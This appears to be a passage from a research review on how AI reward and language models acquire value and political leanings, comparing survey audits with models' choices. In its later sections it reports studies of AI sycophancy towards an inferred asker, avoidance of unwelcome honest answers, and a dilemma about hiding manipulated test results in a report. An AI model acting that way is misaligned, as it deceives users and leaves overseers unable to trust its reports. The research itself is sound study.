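Many public datasets have far fewer than 100,000 pairs. MultiPref, for example, has about 10,000, though HH-RLHF has 160,800. That threshold is only a rough guide. Each result comes from a single trained model, so chance may explain some of the differences between results from different amounts of data. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, which may have helped inherited leanings survive. The models were also small. Comparisons of larger base models suggest the gap may be harder to close in them, but nobody has repeated the controlled training at that size.

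The result for 630,000 pairs is weaker evidence about the effect of data quantity than it seems. The team that built those models added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this may have preserved the base model's leanings too. The two models that put "LOVE" and "freedom" first in the 2025 study come from the same family, so the best-known example of the contrast may be unusually strong.

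The Qwen result is harder to explain away. Qwen's reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and its difference from the other two seemed, if anything, to widen in the Skywork run. It was trained on the same data with the ordinary Bradley–Terry method. Christian and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory.

Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in their architecture as well as their training text, so these experiments can't show what in pretraining produced the leanings. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of text directly, though in language models rather than reward models. It varied how the training text portrayed AI, then gave every model identical further training, including 270,000 preference pairs. Models trained on more positive accounts of AI still behaved better than the baseline afterwards. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025)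 studied cognitive biases instead, and found that language models mostly kept those of their pretrained version even when researchers swapped the instruction data used to fine-tune them.

### Why ordinary preference data changes so little

A reward model can learn little about values from comparisons between responses that express nearly the same ones. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that in two popular datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the chosen and rejected responses mostly took similar positions on topics such as immigration, and differed in length, tone or style.

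Bhatia and colleagues followed language models through training, asking them 550 questions adapted from PRISM and having GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The biggest changes came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. One set of examples raised a small Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, most of it in the first tenth of training. Another set barely changed neutrality but made the model more supportive. If a developer builds a reward model from an instruction-tuned model, the reward model may therefore inherit values from such examples as well as from pretraining.

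The researchers say that preference training on the two popular datasets then caused "minimal to no" change. That seems too strong, because one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 points. Most of the other shifts were much smaller.

The researchers then wrote a dataset in which one response to each prompt supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimisation on only 9,453 prompts raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points when the chosen responses were supportive. When the chosen responses were opposed, a stance the model had rarely taken before, it moved only part of the way towards opposition. A small amount of data that directly contrasts values may therefore shift a model more than 100,000 ordinary comparisons do, though the two studies measured different things.

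Even with this dataset, training through a separate reward model with PPO barely changed the language model's values on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on drifting from the starting model, and a smaller penalty allowed larger shifts. So the language model's values can stay the same even if the reward model has learned something new.

### Honesty and kindness during training

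Word lists show which values a model ranks higher, but not how it trades one off against another in a particular situation. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied such a trade-off using a model of human politeness. Someone has baked a cake, and the speaker thinks it deserves, say, one star out of five. The speaker must choose among eight descriptions, four words and their negations, such as "not amazing". The model assumes that the speaker weighs three goals:

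utility = w₁ × informing the listener + w₂ × making the listener feel good + w₃ × appearing to have the right balance of honesty and kindness

The speaker is more likely to choose a description with higher utility. Researchers can estimate the three weights by recording which descriptions a language model picks for each star rating.

Murthy and colleagues tracked these weights in eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two training methods (direct preference optimisation and PPO). The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on informing the listener, and HH-RLHF to more weight on the listener's feelings. But throughout training, Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did, and Llama put more weight on appearances. The preference data changed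 both models but did not make their profiles converge, and Christian and colleagues found much the same for agency and communion.

One measure, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, did converge to a similar value in all four PPO runs. This may be because they all used the same existing reward model, ArmoRM, whose developers had trained it on parts of both datasets. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3, so these runs can't show whether reward models built on Qwen and Llama would weigh honesty and kindness differently. Both starting models were instruction-tuned, and some of the lasting difference between them may come from that tuning.

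### Finding the source of a mismatch

Suppose annotators say that family and friendship matter more than personal freedom, and would choose accordingly if asked. A developer trains a reward model on their comparisons of travel tips and computer code, and it ranks "freedom" above "family". If none of those comparisons bears on how the annotators weigh these values, the ranking came mostly from the base model. A researcher who took the model's scores for the annotators' revealed preferences would then wrongly conclude that they don't live by what they say.

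The cause of a real mismatch can be just as unclear. In 2025, Christian and colleagues compared the ten reward models' rankings of several thousand people, things and concepts with rankings by visitors to the website EloEverything. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two models. Visitors put "Universe" first, while the models ranked it about 320th on average. The visitors were not the annotators who labelled the preference data, and they did not represent any wider population, so the gap could come from who voted, from the preference data, or from pretraining.

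Chen and colleagues compared PRISM participants' stated priorities with the participants' own ratings, without using a reward model, so pretraining can't explain the weak match they found. Pretraining becomes a possible explanation when a reward model's scores are used in place of people's choices.

It is also unclear how much inherited leanings matter in ordinary use. Few users ask a model to name the greatest thing in the world in one word. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers of several words, but a complete reply to someone deciding whether to move away from their parents also has to be relevant, accurate and clear. Nobody has measured how much a leaning towards agency would change the score of such a reply. The controlled experiments tracked only agency and communion, and other values might be easier or harder to change.

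Developers can check for an inherited leaning by training reward models from two different base models on the same preference data. If one ranks "freedom" first and the other "love", the annotators can't have caused the difference, because both models learned from the same choices. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it may come from the annotators' choices or from similar text in the base models' pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from different pretraining runs still shared some errors, such as giving high scores to overly long answers that didn't address the request.

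## Comparing model opinions with survey populations

Researchers use opinion audits to find out whose opinions a model's answers most resemble. They put survey questions to the model and compare its answers with those of a surveyed population or group. An audit could show, for example, which groups would agree most with a reward model that ranks "freedom" above "family". Most audits examine finished language models, but a few examine reward models.

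### From a survey question to a score

Suppose a poll asks people how worried they are about robots taking their jobs, and 50% answer "very", 30% "somewhat" and 20% "not at all". These shares are the population's opinion distribution. To get the model's distribution, researchers usually show it the same question with the answers labelled A, B and C, and record the probability it gives to each letter as the next token. They ignore all other tokens and rescale the three probabilities to add up to 1.

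Suppose the model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Here 0.3 has to move two steps, from "very" to "not at all", so the distance is 0.6. With N answers, the distance can be at most N − 1, which gives a score between 0 and 1:

score = average over all questions of (1 − distance / (N − 1))

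On this question the model scores 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7. If its probabilities were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the same share would be misplaced, but by only one step, and the score would be 0.85. A measure that ignores the order of the answers would give both sets of probabilities the same score.

A high score means that the model's answers are spread out like the population's, which is different from agreeing with the majority. On this question, a model that picks among the three answers at random also scores 0.85, while one that always gives the most popular answer scores only 0.65.

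### Before and after training on feedback

This score comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, and tested nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Every model matched the US public's opinions less closely than any of 60 demographic groups did.

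The opinions of pretrained-only models were closest to those of people who were politically moderate, low-income, and Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. AI21's tuned model showed no such shift. The table gives scores for one OpenAI model of each kind.

| Group | davinci (pretrained only) | text-davinci-003 (tuned on human feedback) |
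|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model was further than the pretrained model from every group in the table, including liberals. Liberals and people with high incomes moved up the ranking only because their scores dropped less than other groups' scores did.

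The tuned model's answers were also much more one-sided. It typically gave a single option a probability above 0.99, and its answers showed over 99% approval of Joe Biden, though Democrats' own answers vary. On contentious topics, its answers matched the most common answers among liberals and moderates better than the full range of their answers. Its lean depended on the topic, and on religion its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

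Three months later, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, trained on human feedback and a set of written principles, and used a different distance measure, Jensen–Shannon, which ignores the order of the answers. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia, and parts of Europe and South America.

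The model was again more one-sided than people. Offered a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of people in the US, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose the economy. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model's answers moved towards Russians' answers but sometimes overshot. For example, it gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a view that about 31% of Russians held. Translating the questions into Russian did not bring the model's answers closer to Russians' views.

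Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) did find an effect in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, when they compared pretrained Llama 2 and Mistral models with chat models built on them. They used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in seven countries had answered. Pretrained Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Pretrained Llama 2 was already closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion. In Llama 2 Chat, that gap was 4.5 points for Jordan, up from 0.3, and 3.1 points for China, up from 1.4. The gap did not grow significantly for Germany or Australia.

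The two results may be compatible. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of one kind of training. Ryan and colleagues started from the pretrained model, so their comparison includes the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage changed models' stances more than preference training did.

Ryan and colleagues found that their four chat models all moved towards American opinion. Human annotators cannot have directly caused most of this shift, because only Llama 2 Chat learned from people's preferences, while the other three models learned from GPT-4's judgements.

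### Groups whose answers are close to random

A model can seem to represent a group without having learned anything about it. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. Many models tended to pick whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders to remove such biases, pretrained-only models gave every answer about the same probability. This was true both for a question about the respondent's sex, where the population splits almost evenly, and for one about having given birth in the past year, where nearly everyone answers "no".

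Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were mostly no closer to the census. Even GPT-4, the model most like the population, gave answers closer to the census than to an even spread on only six of the 25 questions.

A model that answers at random will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose one group splits 40–30–30 over three ordered answers and another splits 70–20–10. A random model scores 0.95 for similarity to the first group and 0.70 for the second. A model that always gives the first answer scores 0.55 and 0.80. The two models therefore seem closer to different groups, although neither has learned anything about either group.

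In the Pew polls behind OpinionQA, people with low incomes gave the most evenly divided answers of any income group, as did moderates among ideological groups and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. The pretrained-only models seemed to represent these groups best. Answers were least evenly divided for people over 65 when grouped by age and for widowed people when grouped by marital status, and all nine models matched both groups poorly.

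Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after tuning could be an artifact too. As the example shows, a model's favoured group can change just because the model becomes more decisive. But Santurkar and colleagues had changed the order of the answers and got similar results, so a bias towards option A is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

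### Audits of newer models

Recent chat models still lean towards Democrats' answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,540 Pew questions. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

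Törnberg and Schimmel then told the models who was asking, using 500 of the more partisan questions. The models had been closer to Democrats on these questions 70–77% of the time. This share fell to 14–43% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat, though it had less room to rise than to fall. With no identity given, the models mostly guessed that the questioner was a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the more Democratic one 75% of the time.

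The lean is therefore real under the usual audit conditions, but it partly reflects the model's prediction of who is asking. Random answering can't explain this, because random answers would not shift toward a Republican asker's views.

Tuning still makes models' answers less like the public's range of answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained-only and tuned versions of three models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models answered in their own words, as if in an interview, and an AI judge matched each reply to one of the survey's four options. The table converts the results to the score used above. The last column comes from a separate test in which each model predicted the percentage of people who chose each option.

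| Model | Pretrained only, answering | Tuned, answering | Tuned, predicting percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The tuned models' own answers matched the public's no better than an even spread of answers would. Two of the three models did much better when they predicted what percentage of people gave each answer, and Claude Opus 4.6, which took only the prediction test, scored 0.91. Tuned models can therefore have fairly accurate information about what the public thinks and still give a narrow range of answers themselves. When Grief-Albert and colleagues told the tuned models to answer as a member of a group, such as Democrats or Protestants, the answers differed between groups about twice as much as they do among real people.

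Other recent audits mostly agree that language models lean left. In *Large Means Left* (2025), every language model tested matched left-leaning German parties better than right-leaning ones, and larger models leaned further left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) places pretrained-only models slightly left of centre but warns that their often incoherent text may hide a stronger lean. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 matched each of its six closest countries about equally well, which the paper interprets as an "average" view that belongs to no single country.

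### An audit of seven reward models

Tests of finished language models can't show what their reward models prefer. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) applied the method directly to seven open reward models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three OpenAssistant models, one built on DeBERTa and two on Pythia.

A reward model doesn't produce answers, so Yang gave each one a survey question together with one possible answer and recorded the score, then repeated this for the other answers. A formula called softmax turned the scores into shares:

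share of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The shares therefore estimate how often annotators would pick each answer as the best response, not how many people hold that opinion.

The shares also depend heavily on how widely a reward model spreads its scores. In the table below, three reward models rank the same three answers in the same order but score them on different scales. The last column compares each model's shares with a population that splits 50–30–20.

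| Scores for the three answers | Shares after softmax | Match with population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.65 |

Real reward models vary at least this much. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measured an average occupational bias of 26.975 points in one reward model and 0.002 in another. The paper warns against reading this as a real difference in bias, because the scales are arbitrary. Score gaps have a meaning under Bradley–Terry training, but developers use different losses and kinds of data, so the same gap may not mean the same thing in two models.

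This makes Yang's absolute scores hard to interpret. On PRISM, they ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger Pythia model, and they varied much more between reward models than between demographic groups. The PRISM test used participants' feedback on chatbot responses and the Jensen–Shannon distance, so its scores are not comparable with OpinionQA's. They also come closer to measuring agreement with people's choices than with their opinions.

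Yang puts more weight on which groups each model matched best. On 493 OpinionQA questions, the groups ranked in a similar order for the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups ranked low.

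The average correlation between the models' rankings was highest for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and lower for the two attributes in the main finding, region (0.45) and education (0.42). These lower figures don't necessarily mean that the finding is weak, because the average for gender, which had two groups, was also low (0.43) even though six of the seven models ranked the groups the same way. On PRISM the rankings were less consistent, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.66 across attributes.

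Yang argues that the shared order matters because training depends on relative rewards, so reward models with the same preference rankings would produce the same language model. But Yang's correlations compare rankings of groups, not rankings of responses. Two reward models could slightly favour opposite answers and still both seem closest to the most evenly divided group, because both are close to random. The size of the score gaps also matters when training penalises drift from the starting model.

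Yang also tested whether the reward models favoured stereotypes. One item describes an Arab man from the Middle East, followed by three options: "He is a pacifist", a sentence calling him a probable terrorist, and an irrelevant remark about a dog. UltraRM and LLM-Blender tended to prefer the stereotyped sentences in this dataset, while Beaver and two of the OpenAssistant models showed little preference even between sensible and irrelevant ones. In another test, the text did not answer some of the questions, and the right response was that nobody could know. Beaver never scored that response highest, while the smaller Pythia model usually did. The models therefore differed more in their stereotypes than in their rankings of groups.

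Adding a personal description such as "I currently reside in the South" to the prompt did not reliably bring a reward model's opinions closer to those of the person's group. Most models matched the group better without the description.

### Why the favoured groups differ

The opinions of Yang's reward models were closest to those of less educated Southerners, while the opinions of OpenAI's tuned language models were closest to those of educated, wealthy liberals. Reward models help to tune language models, so one might expect both audits to find the closest match with the same group.

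Yang's result looks much more like OpinionQA's result for pretrained-only models, which also favoured people with low incomes and disfavoured strong ideologies. Near-random answers most likely explain the similarity. If a reward model gives all the answers to a survey question similar scores, softmax produces nearly equal shares, and the model will seem closest to the most evenly divided groups. Tuned models that put 99% of the probability on one answer will favour other groups. Researchers could check this explanation directly by ranking the groups by their distance from an even split and seeing whether the reward models' order is the same.

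Differences in training data may also have led the models to favour different answers. OpenAI's contractors followed the company's instructions, while the seven reward models learned from various public datasets, and Starling's feedback came from GPT-4. The reward models may also have scored the answers as chatbot responses. A high score for "a very good thing" might mean that the answer was clear or cheerful, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

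The reward models' age limits what Yang's audit shows about current systems. Yang ran the models in 2024, most date from 2023, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. As Yang acknowledges, newer reward models need the same test. Until they are tested, the finding about less educated Southerners is best treated as a result about seven older models and one way of turning scores into shares. Age alone can't explain the contrast, though, because OpinionQA's language models are at least as old.

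### Countries and political statements

Comparing scores for matched responses avoids the softmax step. Ryan and colleagues did this with the Starling reward model, using 554 questions from Reddit such as "Which country has the best flag?" They answered each question with each of 181 countries and ranked the countries by score. They then reversed the ranks for negative questions, such as which country people never want to visit, and averaged each country's ranks across all the questions.

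Starling's ranking of countries correlated with Gallup polls in which Americans rated about 20 foreign countries, at 0.926 for the 2017 poll and 0.849 for the 2023 poll. Britain, Canada, Japan and France came near the top in the model's ranking and in both polls, and North Korea came last. Across all 181 countries, Starling ranked Morocco first, the US second and Slovenia third, so American opinion does not fully predict the ranking.

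These are opinions about countries, whereas GlobalOpinionQA measures agreement with the opinions of people who live there. Starling's ranking also hardly affected the language model trained with it. That model ranked countries in much the same way as other models built on Mistral, probably because its preference training contained few questions of this kind.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, but these also differed in their training data and methods.

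The left lean was strongest on climate change and animal rights, at about 1.4 points in a regression covering all three models. On taxation, the right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 points higher. One of the three models, UltraRM, was also in Yang's audit. A reward model can favour left-leaning statements in matched pairs and still seem close to Southerners with less education, because the matched pairs test measures which side scores higher, while the survey comparison measures how the shares are spread across answers.

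Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using material such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the little political content they found. The resulting models still gave left-leaning statements higher scores in 11 of 12 cases, though the regression suggests a much smaller lean. Differences in writing style explained the lean in only one of the four datasets. Its source is unknown, but it may come from associations learned in pretraining. A reward model can therefore acquire a political lean even if no annotator has chosen between political opinions.

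### What an audit can show about annotators

A reward model that matches a population's survey answers matches the opinions those people stated to a pollster. The people whose choices trained the model were judging responses rather than answering a poll, and they may have been different people with different opinions.

In the earlier example of a city-centre car ban, an annotator supported the ban but picked the response that set out both sides. A reward model trained on many such choices will score the balanced response highest. If an audit then has the model score "ban cars", "allow cars" and "it depends", it may score "it depends" far above the other two and seem far from its annotators' opinions.

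Starling's ranking of countries resembles Americans' opinions, but its training preferences came from GPT-4. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the resemblance that Americans labelled the data.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the contractors in the InstructGPT survey, who were mostly young and had degrees. They warn that this resemblance doesn't show who the annotators were, because OpenAI had not published the data or workforce behind its commercial models. Similarly, the Anthropic model in GlobalOpinionQA received its human feedback mainly from North Americans and gave answers close to theirs, but its mostly English pretraining text could have had the same effect.

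To link the opinions to the choices, researchers would need to ask the annotators the survey questions. They could then group the annotators by their answers, train a reward model on each group's choices from the same starting point, and check whether each model came closest to the opinions of its own group. Ali and colleagues similarly trained language models on feedback from liberals and conservatives, but they measured traits such as toxicity and emotional awareness, not agreement with either group's opinions.

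## Whether a model's survey answers predict what it does

People ask chatbots to draft an essay about taxes or to help them decide whether to report a colleague, but rarely to choose between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". An opinion audit is informative about ordinary use only if the model's answers stay much the same when the question is asked in another form and match what the model does with real requests.

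### Letters, order and scales

In their test with census questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much each model favoured the letter A across different answer orders:

A-bias = average probability of picking A − 1 / number of answers

On a question with two answers, a model that responds only to their content has a bias of 0, and one that always picks A has a bias of 0.5. All 43 models had a substantial bias. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer almost always gave the same letter, and tuning on instructions or human feedback did not reduce the problem. For GPT-2, swapping the answers "male" and "female" in a question about sex could make an apparently male population appear female.

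The letter itself seems to matter, because the bias remained when the researchers moved A to other positions. Other studies have found models that favour the last answer. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that the size of such biases is better established than their direction. Neither telling a model that the order is random nor having it reason first removes them. The paper describes varying the order as the only workable remedy for commercial models that return only text.

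Larger models are sensitive to format too. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and varied whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of these changes often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries. An audit could therefore place a model nearer to one country or another depending on how the auditor numbered the options.

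Khan and colleagues also tried a less direct test. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.770 on preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks, on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 0.015 on preferences about hierarchy. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also had a large effect on some values and little on others. These changes are more substantial than renumbering a scale, since reasoning first may lead the model to take into account something relevant in the letter. But an auditor who tried only one version of the prompt would not know which results depended on that choice.

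### Forcing a model to take a side

Many audits also require an opinion from a model that would not otherwise give one. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the quiz to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

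When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to pick an option, none of their ten models picked one every time. Two Mistral models did so for 71% and 76% of the statements, while three of the four GPT models never did. In a sample of 100 invalid responses, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 and gave arguments for both sides in 63. It refused to answer at all in only six.

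The researchers then added pressure to the prompts, with phrases such as "or I will lose my job". GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 almost never did, and the Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt threatened bad consequences. So the method of forcing an answer affects which models an audit can include.

Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Röttger and colleagues tried ten versions of the opening question on the two most compliant models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2, on a scale where −10 is furthest left. Across the ten versions, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

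Finally, the researchers asked for short pieces of writing, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement went the other way, so the difference is systematic. The models may lean towards "agree" when they see a list of options, or towards disagreement when they write an opinion piece. The written test still put pressure on the models, because the prompt told them to take a clear stance.

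Offering a model a neutral option can remove an apparent preference. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

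Khan and colleagues read this as a sign that the model values lives equally when it is free to. But "no preference" is also only a survey answer. An employer who tells a pollster that nationality makes no difference may still favour some applicants, and we would have to look at whom the employer hires to find out.

### Stated values and choices in dilemmas

Several studies compare the values a language model states with its choices in concrete situations. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, built AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 scenarios written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results. Exposing the manipulation would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients, and the model must choose whether to hide the truth in its report.

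Claude also labelled each action with the values that supported it, chosen from a list of 16. If a model reports the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over values such as protection. Elo ratings, which were devised for chess, then turn the wins and losses into a ranking. For the stated ranking, Chiu and colleagues asked models which of two values mattered more, using every pair in both orders and five wordings.

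The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, two unrelated rankings will often produce a correlation of this size, and it would have to go beyond about ±0.5 to be clearly different from zero. The stated rankings failed to predict the choices, but the negative correlations are too weak to show that the models did the reverse of what they stated.

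The choices were somewhat more consistent across five kinds of setting than the statements were across five wordings. Agreement was 0.762 for choices and 0.550 for statements with Claude, and 0.692 and 0.629 with GPT-4o. Human raters checked 150 dilemmas and mostly agreed that the labelled values supported the actions, but a model may pick an action for a reason other than the labelled value. For example, if privacy usually supports the more cautious action, a model trained to be cautious will seem to value privacy highly.

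Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, such as work in India or religion in the US. The models then chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. In one example, a model rejected "social power" at work in India but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a gap between value and action, but these are also ordinary duties of a manager.

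The headline F1 scores make the gap between statements and actions look wider than it is. F1 here depends on how well the two tasks match on the minority of "disagree" answers, and the models averaged between 0.18 and 0.56 out of 1. Statements and actions conflicted in 14–19% of all cases. If a model agreed with 75% of values in each task, independently, its statements and actions would conflict 37.5% of the time, so the statements did partly predict the actions. GPT-3.5's conflicts were mostly in one direction. In 1,385 of 1,421 conflicts, it rejected the value and then chose the action that expressed it, which might reflect a bias toward the more positive-sounding action.

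### What happens when "it depends" is an answer

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the gap between stated and revealed values comes from forcing models to choose. The study tested 24 models on Chiu and colleagues' 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas. In one version, a model had to pick one of two values or actions. In the other, it could also answer that the two were equal or that the choice depended on the situation.

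The researchers ranked the values using only the decisive answers, since a neutral answer doesn't put either value ahead. They then compared each model's stated ranking with the ranking from its choices, under three combinations of rules. The last column shows how strongly the match between the two rankings was associated with general capability among the 16 models that had a capability score.

| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between stated and chosen values | Link with capability |
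|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement in the second row to the removal of weak preferences. Suppose a model firmly puts truthfulness above creativity but has no general view on privacy and justice. If it must choose between privacy and justice, the wording may determine its choice, which then counts as much toward the ranking as the firm preference. With a neutral option, only the firm preference affects the ranking. The link with capability was statistically significant only in the second row (p = 0.02).

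Some of the improvement might come from the wording of the questions rather than the change in the list of answers. The forced baseline reproduced Chiu and colleagues' protocol, whose questions included "Which is a more important value to you?" The new questions made the conflict between the two values explicit, which is closer to the situation in a dilemma. A test that changed only the list of answers would separate the two effects.

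The third row does not show that models contradict themselves, because many of their answers were neutral. Neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of responses to the stated questions, depending on the model. They were also very common in the dilemmas, and some Mistral models gave them in nearly every scenario. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model just under that limit could have made only about 30 decisive choices in 3,000 dilemmas. That is too few to rank 16 values, so even a model with consistent priorities would probably show a correlation near zero.

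A neutral answer may be a fair prediction of behaviour. A chatbot advising a user can ask for more details, and "it depends" may be what it would tell the user. A forced choice makes sense for a model that is drafting a report, because it has to either include manipulated results or leave them out.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions and telling it always to favour the higher-ranked value. A few small models then made choices somewhat closer to their rankings, but many others, including all the Claude models, moved further away. An earlier study found that such instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. Long lists of priorities may therefore be hard to apply to a complicated case.

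### From hypothetical choices to actual work

A model that chooses an action in a story is still answering a question, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object to calling such answers revealed preferences when the choice has no consequences. They had each of 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one it picked. They also randomized the order of the options and corrected for each model's position bias, which was large in several cases.

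The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. According to the published ratings, they would choose an otherwise similar question without that problem about 86% of the time. This would be hard to discover by asking a model whether it values honesty. Doing the task may not be a real stake for a language model, as money is for a person in an economics experiment, but the choice at least determines what the model produces.

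*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or saving members of different religions. The choices were very coherent, and a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. AI judges that were not shown the promise compared the entries.

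| First prompt compared with second | First prompt's win rate |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well, or not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

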